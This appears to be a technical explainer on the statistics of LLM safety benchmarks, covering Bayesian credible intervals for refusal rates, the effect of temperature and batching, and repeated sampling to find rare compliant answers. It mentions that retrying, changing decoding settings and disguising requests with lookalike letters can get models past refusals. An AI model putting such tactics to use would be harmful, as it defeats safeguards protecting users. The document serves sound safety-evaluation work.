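# Sampling uncertainty in LLM safety benchmarks: Bayesian intervals for refusal rates and pairwise preferences

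## What a refusal rate and a win rate measure

Researchers often use benchmarks to test the behavior of large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a benchmark, the model answers a fixed list of prompts, and a judge labels each answer 1 or 0. The judge may be a person, a second language model, or a simple rule, such as checking whether the answer opens with a stock phrase of refusal. The average of these labels is the figure reported in the results table, for example the share of harmful requests that the model refused.

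A model that refuses a request on one attempt may comply on the next, so a second run of the same benchmark can produce a different score. Bayesian statistics can quantify the resulting uncertainty, but this requires care in defining what the score estimates.

### Two benchmarks and their labels

The first running case is refusal. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, assembled 100 harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. One of them asks for a business plan for a fake charity that pockets its donations. For a refusal benchmark, the judge returns 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it does not. (JailbreakBench itself exists to score attacks on models, so its own judge checks whether the attack succeeded, and there a positive label is bad news. Which outcome gets the 1 is pure convention, but it pays to check.)

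The second case is preference between two models. MT-Bench is a set of 80 open-ended questions on topics from creative writing to mathematics. Models A and B both answer a question, and the judge compares the two answers. The label is 1 if the judge prefers A's answer and 0 if it prefers B's or calls a tie. A's win rate is the average label over all questions. A win rate of 45% for A does not imply 55% for B, because some of the zeros may be ties.

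A yes-or-no label is a coarse summary of a response, and the refusal rate can change a lot depending on where the judge draws the line. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) used three labels: refuse, partial and comply. One request for a copyrighted passage, run 20 times under various settings, produced 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones. The refusal rate is 17 out of 20 if partial answers count as refusals and 10 out of 20 if they count as compliance.

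Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts on which the response did not facilitate the harm. In one scenario, the model declined to name an injection dose but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and flagged many such answers for their procedural detail, even where they discouraged drug use, whereas a judge that looked only for an opening refusal would have passed them.

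### Why a high refusal rate is not a safety score

A model can reach a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests by refusing everything. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *XSTest* that such a model would be harmless but useless. They wrote 250 safe prompts that use similar words to unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. For example, they paired a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process with one about killing a person.

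Over-refusal is refusing a harmless prompt because it looks harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes it as a side effect of safety training: when developers raise the refusal rate for harmful prompts, the rate for these harmless ones can rise too. To check for over-refusal, JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request about a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. Chao and colleagues concede that some of the harmless requests are borderline and that providers might disagree about them.

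Anthropic's figures show why harmless response and over-refusal rates should be reported together. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the conversation), Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful prompts and refused 0% of benign ones. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer chat application, these rates rose to 99.53% and 0.34%. The gain in harmless responses looks well worth the small rise in over-refusal. Because the rates change with the instructions, "the refusal rate of Fable 5.1" is an incomplete description unless it also specifies everything the tester added to the model.

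### The probability behind a single label

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Under ordinary settings, the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, and an early draw can change the rest of the answer. Each prompt therefore has a probability distribution over possible answers, and each generation (one output for one prompt) is a single draw from it.

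Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through each of four open models five times, using a fairly random sampling setting. Depending on the model, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the prompts received more than one label across the five runs. These models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and the study used three labels, which leave more room for disagreement than two. The percentages are therefore not reliable estimates for other models, although the same prompt can give different outcomes in those models too.

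This motivates the central definition. Let $x_m$ be prompt number $m$ in the benchmark, $y$ a possible output, $p(y \mid x_m)$ the probability that the system produces that output under the stated sampling settings, and $b(y)$ the judge's label, 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The refusal probability of prompt $m$ is the expected label:

$$\theta_m = \mathbb{E}[b(y)] = \sum_y b(y)\, p(y \mid x_m)$$

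Since $b(y)$ is always 0 or 1, the sum adds up the probabilities of all the outputs that the judge counts as refusals. For example, suppose a toy model has four possible replies to a request. Two are differently worded refusals, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and two are compliant answers, with probabilities 0.15 and 0.05. Then $\theta_m$ is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A real model has far too many possible outputs to sum over, so testers have to estimate $\theta_m$ by generating outputs repeatedly and counting how many are refusals.

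The win probability is defined the same way, except that each draw is a pair of outputs, one from each model, and $b$ is 1 when the judge prefers model A's output. Both definitions use the judge's labels as given, so the judge's mistakes shift $\theta_m$ itself.

The refusal probability $\theta_m$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but the label a tester observes is either 0 or 1. A single response is more likely than not to be a refusal whether $\theta_m$ is 0.55 or 0.999. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to release a model, because a user who can retry will usually get past a refusal within a few attempts when $\theta_m$ is 0.55.

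The refusal rate of a benchmark with $M$ prompts is the average of their refusal probabilities, $(\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_M)/M$. A single-run score estimates this rate by replacing each $\theta_m$ with one observed label. The estimate is correct on average if the tester samples under the stated settings, but any particular run may give a score above or below the true rate.

### From probabilities to counts

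One generation with refusal probability $\theta$ behaves like one toss of a weighted coin: 1 with probability $\theta$, 0 with probability $1 - \theta$. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli distribution. Toss the coin $n$ times and the number of ones, $r$, follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(r \mid n, \theta) = \binom{n}{r}\, \theta^r (1-\theta)^{n-r}$$

The first factor is the number of orders in which $r$ refusals can occur among $n$ generations, and the rest is the probability of each order.

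If a tester generates five responses to the toy prompt with $\theta = 0.8$, the chance of five refusals is about 33%, of four 41%, of three 20%, and of two or fewer 6%. So five refusals out of five may well come from a prompt on which the model complies one time in five on average.

The formula assumes that the generations are independent and that $\theta$ stays the same throughout. In practice, the first assumption means starting a fresh conversation for each generation, and the second fails if the provider updates the model during the test.

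### From counts back to probabilities

The binomial formula gives the probability of each possible count when $\theta$ is known. A tester knows the counts but not $\theta$, and can use Bayes' rule to infer it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a value of $\theta$ after seeing the data is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability of the data if that value were true. The distribution of $\theta$ before seeing the data is called the prior, and the distribution afterwards is called the posterior.

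To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a prompt's refusal probability can only be 0.50, 0.80 or 0.99, and the tester initially considers the three values equally likely. The model then refuses the prompt all five times it is tested.

| Candidate value of θ | Prior | Chance of five refusals in five | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33% | 3% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 33% | 33% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 33% | 95% | 73% |

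If a model refuses a prompt five times in a row, its true refusal rate on that prompt is very unlikely to be as low as 50%. But there is still a one-in-four chance that it complies at least 20% of the time, which is hardly reassuring for a harmful request.

These results depend on the prior. A more suspicious tester, who began with 80% on the value 0.50 and 10% on each of the other two, would finish with 16%, 21% and 62%. But after fifteen refusals in fifteen, both testers would put about 96% on the value 0.99. They converge quickly because they disagreed about 0.50, which a run of refusals soon rules out. A disagreement about 0.98 versus 0.99 could last through hundreds of generations, since both values predict nearly the same data. Safety testing often depends on values that close to 1, so the choice of prior deserves more attention than it might in other fields.

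In a real analysis, $\theta$ can take any value from 0 to 1, and the usual prior is a smooth curve from the Beta family of distributions. The logic is the same as in the table.

### Credible intervals, confidence intervals and coverage

People usually summarise a posterior distribution with a range, such as a 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability. The older and more familiar confidence interval means something different, even though an analyst could report either one as 0.64 to 0.95 for some prompt.

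If the interval from 0.64 to 0.95 is a 95% credible interval, then $\theta_m$ lies in it with probability 95%, given the model and the prior. Intervals built this way are not guaranteed to contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that does have this guarantee, but it does not follow that this particular interval contains $\theta_m$ with probability 95%.

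Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that readers very often interpret a confidence interval as if it were a Bayesian credible interval. The mistake is understandable, since most people want the probability that the particular interval they have contains the true value.

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated studies in which it contains the true value. Analysts can measure the coverage of both credible and confidence intervals by simulation. They pick a true value, generate artificial data from it, build the interval, check whether it contains the true value, and repeat the process many times. Bowyer and colleagues did this for benchmark scores with one label per question. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% confidence interval, which relies on a normal approximation, contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Bayesian intervals with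 a uniform prior stayed close to their stated level even for much smaller benchmarks.

That comparison somewhat favored the Bayesian intervals, because the simulation drew its true values from the uniform distribution used as the prior. But the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the textbook ones when the true values were drawn differently and the prior stayed the same. So there is decent evidence that a credible interval can also have good coverage, though its definition doesn't guarantee this.

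### Where the approach came from

For a long time, most benchmark results had no error bars. Evan Miller argued for them in a 2024 paper, which used confidence intervals based on the normal approximation, with an adjustment for related questions, such as several about the same passage of text. A year later, Bowyer and colleagues discussed Miller's paper at length, taking the need for error bars as settled and arguing over how to compute them. Government testers have moved the same way. *HiBayES*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a Bayesian framework for analysing evaluations whose results have a layered structure.

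Longjohn, Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, presented the method for repeated generations in *Bayesian Evaluation of Blackbox LLM Behavior*, at a workshop of the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They included two case studies, which they called preliminary, on refusal rates on JailbreakBench and preferences between two models on MT-Bench. "Blackbox" means that the tester needs only the model's outputs.

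The Irvine group holds the list of prompts fixed and asks how precisely a limited number of generations can estimate $\theta_m$ for each prompt. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, the uncertainty instead comes from having a limited number of questions, each sampled from a larger pool.

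## Choose the sampling settings to test under

The refusal probability $\theta_m$ has a definite value only after the tester fixes how the software turns the model's token probabilities into text. The same model can refuse a prompt 88% of the time under one setting and every time under another, so the tester chooses the settings before doing any statistics.

### From one prompt to many possible answers

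A language model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) come from numbers called logits. The model computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. If $l_v$ is the logit of token $v$, its probability is

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(l_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(l_u/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token and appends it to the text. The model then computes new logits for the longer text, and the process repeats until the software draws a special end token or reaches a length limit.

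The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. This product is the $p(y \mid x_m)$ in the definition of $\theta_m$, so anything that changes the token probabilities can change $\theta_m$.

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and concentrates probability on the leading tokens, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and spreads probability more evenly. Logits can't be divided by a temperature of 0, so software treats that setting as greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

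Other settings discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable ones. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so the number kept grows as the probability is spread over more tokens. Both methods rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 before drawing a token.

### An example with one decisive token

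Suppose the first token determines whether the model refuses, and only two tokens are possible. One opens a refusal and has logit 3, and the other opens a compliant answer and has logit 1. At temperature 1, the chance of refusal is $e^3/(e^3 + e^1)$, or about 88%. At temperature 0.5, dividing the logits by 0.5 gives 6 and 2, which raises the chance to about 98%.

| Temperature | Chance of refusal | With nucleus sampling at 0.9 |
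|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 100% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 100% |

Nucleus sampling at 0.9 changes nothing at temperature 1, because the refusal token falls just short of 90% and the software has to keep the other token as well. At temperature 0.5, the refusal token passes 90% alone, so the software discards the compliant one. Compliance drops from 2% to exactly zero, and no number of retries will produce it. (This assumes that the software applies the temperature first. If it applied the cutoff first, both tokens would survive and compliance would stay at 2%.)

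In this example, lowering the temperature makes the more likely outcome even more likely, whether or not that outcome is refusal. With the two logits swapped, going from temperature 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of refusal from 12% to 2%.

Real replies can also switch between refusing and complying after the first token. A model may apologize and then comply, or start to help and then refuse. Suppose the temperature is 1, and 5% of the replies that open as refusals end up compliant, while 10% of those that open compliantly end up as refusals. Then $\theta_m$ is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.10, or about 0.85.

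### The probability belongs to the whole system

*Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the Irvine group's paper, defines $\theta_m$ for a complete system rather than a bare model. The system includes the decoding settings and any system prompt. It may also include several models, tools such as web search, or a step in which the model criticises and revises its own draft.

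Commercial systems have many such parts. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Fable 5.2's reasoning mode is always on, and an effort setting controls how deeply it reasons. The default is high for Fable 5.2 but medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so a tester who keeps the defaults compares the two models at different effort levels.

Safety classifiers can also decline a request to Fable 5.2, and developers can choose to have an older model answer it instead. If the classifiers decline 40% of the generations for some prompt and the older model complies with half of those, switching on the fallback lowers $\theta_m$ by 0.2, although Fable 5.2 itself has not changed. The length limit also matters because reasoning counts toward it. A low limit can end a generation before any visible text appears, and a judge might well label the empty answer a refusal.

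### Deployment settings or temperature 0

Testers who want to know what users will experience should use the same settings as users. Longjohn and colleagues intend to generate responses with the same decoding method as the deployed system. The advantage of temperature 0 is that another laboratory can rerun the test and expect roughly the same answers. A developer comparing two versions of a model can also be more confident that a difference comes from the model and not from random sampling.

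Longjohn and colleagues grant this, but object that deterministic outputs may miss behavior that appears when people use the system with random sampling. Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts, 60 with the logits from the one-token example above and 40 with them swapped. The refusal rate is about 58% at temperature 1 and 60% under greedy decoding. The rates are close, but under greedy decoding the model never complies with the first 60 prompts, while at temperature 1 it complies with each of them about one time in eight. Safety testers need to find these unlikely compliant answers, so temperature 0 is a poor basis for the main refusal rate. It is still useful for checking whether a software update has changed anything.

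A model with public weights has no single deployment setting, because anyone who runs it can choose the temperature. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing the decoding settings alone substantially raised the rate of harmful answers. It also notes that common benchmarks, including JailbreakBench and XSTest, do not prescribe a decoding procedure that keeps refusals stable as the temperature changes. Anyone testing a model with public weights should therefore try several settings and report each separately. Consistency also varies with temperature. Larsen found that repeated runs disagreed on 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

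### Why temperature 0 does not repeat exactly

Disagreement like this 7.8% can occur even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. The usual cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

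A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can determine the order in which the software adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is. The same batch gives the same result every time, but users cannot see or control which other requests are in theirs. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, a popular explanation for varying results, plays no part in ordinary text generation. It showed that a graphics processor repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times returned identical results.

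These rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost tied for first place. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's token choices when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 choices, or 0.19%. In all 62, the two leading logits were less than 0.05 apart.

One changed token can change the rest of an answer, just as an early random draw can. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, about 61% of 500-token answers would contain at least one change. When Thinking Machines Lab requested the same completion 1,000 times at temperature 0, it got 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions had the same first 102 tokens, but 992 then continued with one token and 8 with another.

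A quick check can miss the effect of batching on a model's output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one prompt under greedy decoding. A batch of eight copies gave a different answer from the prompt run alone, starting at token 58, but batches of 32 and 128 gave the same answer as the lone run. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching disturbed more than half of one model's steps at some text lengths and none at others, so a tester who tried only an unaffected length would see perfect repeatability.

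### How often refusal verdicts change

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, measured the effect on refusals directly. They ran open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on JailbreakBench's harmful and harmless requests, using greedy decoding on a single GPU in batches of eight. When they repeated a run, 12% to 58% of the responses were identical character for character, and the refusal verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

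Most of the changes in wording therefore did not change the verdict. The flips also went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Across four to eight repeats per model, the difference between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests varied by only 0.01 to 0.06. A benchmark average at temperature 0 can be fairly stable even when the verdicts on individual prompts change between repeats.

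Zhang and colleagues attribute the variation to batch composition, but some of the flips may come from their judge, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. They describe running it at temperature 0, but users in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reported an error message stating that only the default temperature of 1 was allowed. If that limit applied here, the judge's verdicts were also sampled at random. When Zhang and colleagues had it rejudge the same responses, the results differed from the original verdicts by up to 0.04, about as much as the flips they were measuring. The judge does not affect the 12% to 58% figure, which compares texts. Their study also concentrated on disguised requests, such as ones with Cyrillic lookalikes in place of Latin letters, so the rates for plain requests could differ.

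Repeated greedy runs are also no substitute for sampling. They show how the server's rounding resolves near-ties between tokens. The binomial model does not fit them well because two runs in identical batches give the same output, and a change in server load can change the outcome probabilities midway through a test.

### Repeatable tests at ordinary temperatures

Testers who run a model on their own hardware can remove the effect of batching by using software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical completions this way. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its version of the software, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original.

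Higher numerical precision is another option. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed tokens in 32-bit arithmetic, which takes roughly twice the memory and computation of the usual 16-bit formats. They also tried training models to keep the two leading logits further apart. After this training, 38.1% of answers still differed when run alone and in a batch, down from 53.8%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

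The LMSYS software also accepts a seed with each request. A seed is the starting number for the generator that makes the "random" draws, so the same seed produces the same draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that seeds deal with the randomness of sampling, while batch-invariant software deals with the numerical differences. With both, a tester can sample at the deployment temperature and others can still reproduce every answer, which removes most of the reason to test at temperature 0. Each generation for a given prompt needs a different seed. Twenty generations from one seed would be twenty copies of a single draw, and treating them as independent would make the interval far too narrow.

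### Models with fixed sampling settings

Testers cannot choose the temperature for several leading commercial models. Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k when calling Claude Fable 5.2. For the earlier Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists 1.0 as the only permitted temperature and 0.99 as the minimum top-p, so the model evidently samples from nearly unmodified probabilities.

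OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove temperature and top-p unless they have set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer the "none" setting. GPT-6.1 Terra does, but its default effort is medium, so a tester who switched off reasoning to set the temperature to 0 would test a different system from the one most developers get.

Testers of these models have to use the provider's sampling settings, which are at least the ones users have. A greater danger is that a setting may be ignored without warning. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that the service, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude 5 Sonnet. A tester could send temperature 0, get a normal answer, and record the result as greedy when the model was still sampling. To check, a tester can turn off reasoning and ask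 for a short story several times at temperature 0. If the stories differ from the first few words onward, the model is probably still sampling.

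## Decide whether one generation per prompt is enough

Suppose a model refuses 98 of a benchmark's 100 harmful prompts in a single run, with random sampling at the deployment settings. Two very different models, both with a 98% refusal rate, could produce that score. A "leaky" model refuses each prompt with probability 0.98. A "patchy" model always refuses 98 of the prompts and never refuses the other two.

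If the tester repeats the run, the patchy model scores 98 every time, but the leaky model's score varies with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 1.4 points. The leaky model scores 98 in only 27% of runs, and in 13% it refuses all 100 prompts and looks perfect.

| | Leaky model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 98% | 98% |
| Standard deviation of a single-run score | 1.4 points | 0 |
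| Expected non-refusals in 50 runs | 100 | 100 |
| Prompts with at least one non-refusal after 50 runs | about 64 | 2 |

If the model refuses each prompt with probability 0.98, the chance that it refuses in all 50 generations is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. About 64% of the prompts therefore yield at least one non-refusal, which gives the 64 in the last row.

A developer can study the two prompts that fail on the patchy model, but would learn little from the two that happened to fail on the leaky one, because the next run would probably fail on different prompts. A user who keeps retrying will get the leaky model to comply with any of the 100 requests, after 50 attempts on average, but will get the patchy model to comply with only two of them.

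### One run is enough for an unbiased average

The single-run score $S$ is unbiased, which means that its expected value is exactly the refusal rate. If the generations are independent, its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \theta_m(1-\theta_m) = \frac{\bar\theta(1-\bar\theta) - V}{M}$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the refusal rate and $V$ is the variance of the refusal probabilities across prompts.

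For the leaky model, all the probabilities are equal, so $V$ is 0 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.98 \times 0.02/100}$, or 1.4 points. For the patchy model, $V$ is 0.0196, which cancels the other term, so the standard deviation is 0. Any other benchmark of 100 prompts with a 98% refusal rate has a run-to-run standard deviation between these two values.

The variance shrinks as the number of prompts grows. With 100 prompts and a refusal rate of 50%, the standard deviation can be as high as 5 points, but with 5,000 prompts it cannot exceed 0.7 points. So one generation per prompt can be enough for someone who only wants the average over a large benchmark.

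### One run reveals little about individual prompts

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the latest version of the Irvine group's paper, gives an example of two prompts with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99. If a tester tries to rank them using one label each, the labels tie about 60% of the time.

One generation per prompt can also give the wrong count of unreliable prompts. Suppose a tester wants to know how many of 100 prompts the model refuses at least 95% of the time, and the true refusal probability is 0.94 for every prompt. None of the prompts meets the threshold, but a single run will show about 94 refusals, which the tester could mistake for 94 reliable prompts.

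The worst prompt is just as hard to find. The leaky model refuses every prompt with probability 0.98, so it has no worst prompt. But 87% of its runs contain at least one non-refusal, and in each of those runs at least one prompt has an observed refusal rate of zero.

No analysis of one generation per prompt can show how much the refusal probability varies between prompts. If each prompt's refusal probability $\theta_m$ is drawn at random from a distribution with mean 0.98, each label is a refusal with probability 0.98, however wide the distribution is. A second generation per prompt does give information about the spread, because the probability that both are refusals is the average of $\theta_m^2$, which is about 96% for the leaky model and 98% for the patchy one.

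### A greedy run can be wrong even about the average

Everything so far assumes random sampling at the settings under study. A greedy run can give a different refusal rate. Suppose the first token decides the outcome and the refusal token has a 60% probability on every prompt. Sampling then gives a refusal rate of 60%, while greedy decoding gives 100%. Repeating the greedy run would not correct the error, since it would give 100% again.

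Kher and colleagues compared one greedy run with repeated sampling at temperature 1 on four benchmarks. The two averages agreed on MT-Bench. On JailbreakBench, ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) and GAIA (questions that require web search), the greedy average was above the 95% credible interval for the average under sampling. The gap was largest on GAIA, where the greedy run answered 63% of the questions correctly and the sampled average was about 54%.

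The GAIA test had only 27 questions, so that gap is two or three questions, and another greedy run with fresh search results might have given a different result. The results are good evidence that a greedy run can differ from the sampled average, but weak evidence that it usually scores higher. The greedy run was also a poor guide to which tasks were hard. It failed four of the 15 ALFWorld tasks, but the model completed two of those four in at least 10 of 15 sampled attempts each.

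### How often refusal labels change

The October 2026 version of Larsen's study covers four small open models and 876 harmful prompts from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every prompt under 20 configurations (four temperatures with five random seeds each), for a total of 70,080 responses. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 configurations.

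For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also measured how often the label from a small sample matched the majority label of all five responses at that temperature.

| Temperature | One response | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen uses these figures to recommend one sample per prompt for greedy decoding and more at higher temperatures. At temperature 1, the label of a single response differs from the majority label on about one prompt in ten.

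The majority label of five responses is an unreliable reference, though, especially since the five include the response under test. Suppose the only labels are refusal and compliance, and the refusal probability is 0.6. A random response then has the more likely label 60% of the time, but it agrees with the majority of its own group of five about 70% of the time. In 32% of such groups, most responses comply. The table therefore probably overstates how well one response identifies the more likely label.

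A majority label also discards much of the information a safety tester needs. If a model complies with a request in two of five responses, the majority label is "refuse", and a single refusal counts as correct. The 98.7% at temperature 0 compares greedy responses with other greedy responses, so it shows that greedy decoding is fairly repeatable. It isn't evidence that one greedy response represents what users get at temperature 1.

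The range of 18% to 28% also needs care because it pools four temperatures, while a deployed system normally uses one. It also rises with the number of responses per prompt, since each extra response is another chance to see a second label. A prompt with a refusal probability of 0.98 has a 10% chance of producing both outcomes in five responses and a 33% chance in 20. Such percentages are therefore not directly comparable between studies that used different numbers of responses per prompt.

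The three-way labels raise the figure further. On average across the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label when Larsen distinguished refusals, partial answers and full compliance. The share was 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and 11.4% when they counted as refusals. The last two figures are the relevant ones for a yes-or-no refusal benchmark.

Stability also depends on the choice of prompts. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 copyright-related prompts were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A benchmark without copyright requests might look much steadier.

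### Rare failures over many requests

If a model complies with a request with probability $q = 1 - \theta$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one compliant answer in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

For $q = 0.01$, this rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for 90. (The formula takes $q$ as known. Predicting future failures from a limited number of generations also requires allowing for uncertainty about $q$.)

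In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of accumulation on 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023. With one answer per request, none of their three judges found any compliance. The researchers then collected 100 answers to each request, without changing its wording, at temperature 0.8, their software's default. They counted the requests for which at least one answer was judged compliant.

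The result depended heavily on the judge. The share was 50% with a language model applying a detailed rubric, 80% with a trained classifier, and 100% with a rule that matched only stock refusal phrases. One author's manual check gave about 42%.

The 0% result from one answer per request is compatible with the 50% result from 100. If every request had a 0.7% chance of a compliant answer, about half of the requests would produce at least one compliant answer among 100. Sampling one answer for each of the 50 requests would still produce no compliant answers 70% of the time.

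Judge errors accumulate in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false alarm rate and independent errors would wrongly flag at least one of 50 answers for 39.5% of requests. The stock-phrase rule counted even incoherent text as compliance. The manual check suggests that much of the 50% is real compliance, but it was informal and had no fixed criteria.

Larsen estimated how many attempts a user would need to get the first compliant answer. Of 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, 454 produced at least one compliant answer, and the median for those was two attempts. An expected wait of two attempts means that the model complies about half the time, so the median mostly reflects requests that the models answer fairly often, although Larsen treats it as a weakness even for prompts that the models usually refuse. Twenty responses per combination are too few to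 reveal much about rarer failures.

### More generations find more failing prompts

Even a single random generation per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, concluded that testing each prompt only a few times systematically underestimates how often failures occur, but this is wrong for the average rate. The number of prompts that have failed at least once does grow with more generations.

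Generating more responses per prompt can reveal many more failing prompts even when the overall share of unsafe responses barely changes. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran a later and much larger experiment with 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. They generated five responses per prompt at temperature 0.2, then 150 more in a separate run. For the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses was 7.50% in the short run and 7.54% in the long one, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290.

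At Qwen's failure rate of 7.5%, a fully patchy model would always fail on 427 prompts and never on the others, while a fully leaky model would have a 7.5% chance of failing on each prompt.

| Prompts with at least one failure | Patchy model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Leaky model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 5 generations | 427 | 771 | about 1,840 |
| In 150 generations | 427 | 1,554 | 5,694 |

Qwen is somewhere in between. Nearly three quarters of the prompts produced no failure in 150 generations, but many others failed only occasionally. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failures after five generations, 790 failed at least once in the 150-generation run. Some of these may be false alarms, because the judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200 responses and had 150 chances per prompt to make a mistake.

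Most of this work was unnecessary for estimating the average failure rate. One generation for each of the 5,694 prompts would have given that estimate a standard deviation of at most 0.35 points.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that a substantial part of the rise in observed failures occurs as the number of generations goes from small to moderate, and suggests that a moderate number is often enough. Whether it is enough depends on how rare the failures are that the tester wants to detect. A prompt that fails 0.5% of the time has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 20 generations and a 63% chance in 200.

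### Failures per 100,000 requests

Even a small failure probability can lead to many failures when a system handles many requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) estimated how many using 90 AIR-Bench prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0. Multiplying the average failure probability by 100,000 gives the expected number of failures in 100,000 requests.

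| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3n E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Gemma does worse under every definition of failure, but the ratio between the models ranges from about 2.5 to 11 depending on the definition, so that choice matters more here than a few extra generations would. The totals also apply only to 100,000 requests spread equally over these 90 prompts, and most users of a deployed system don't send requests like these. Because the generations were greedy, the totals may not hold for a system that samples at random.

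Broadwater contrasts these totals with a test of three generations per prompt, in which the two models looked almost equally safe. Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989, on a scale that gives half a point to answers without a clear refusal. But the labels from the 100-generation test, converted to the same scale, give about 0.88 and 0.92. With three generations for each of 90 prompts, the standard deviation of Gemma's score is below 0.02, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap of about 0.10 between its two scores. A difference in scoring or test conditions seems more likely.

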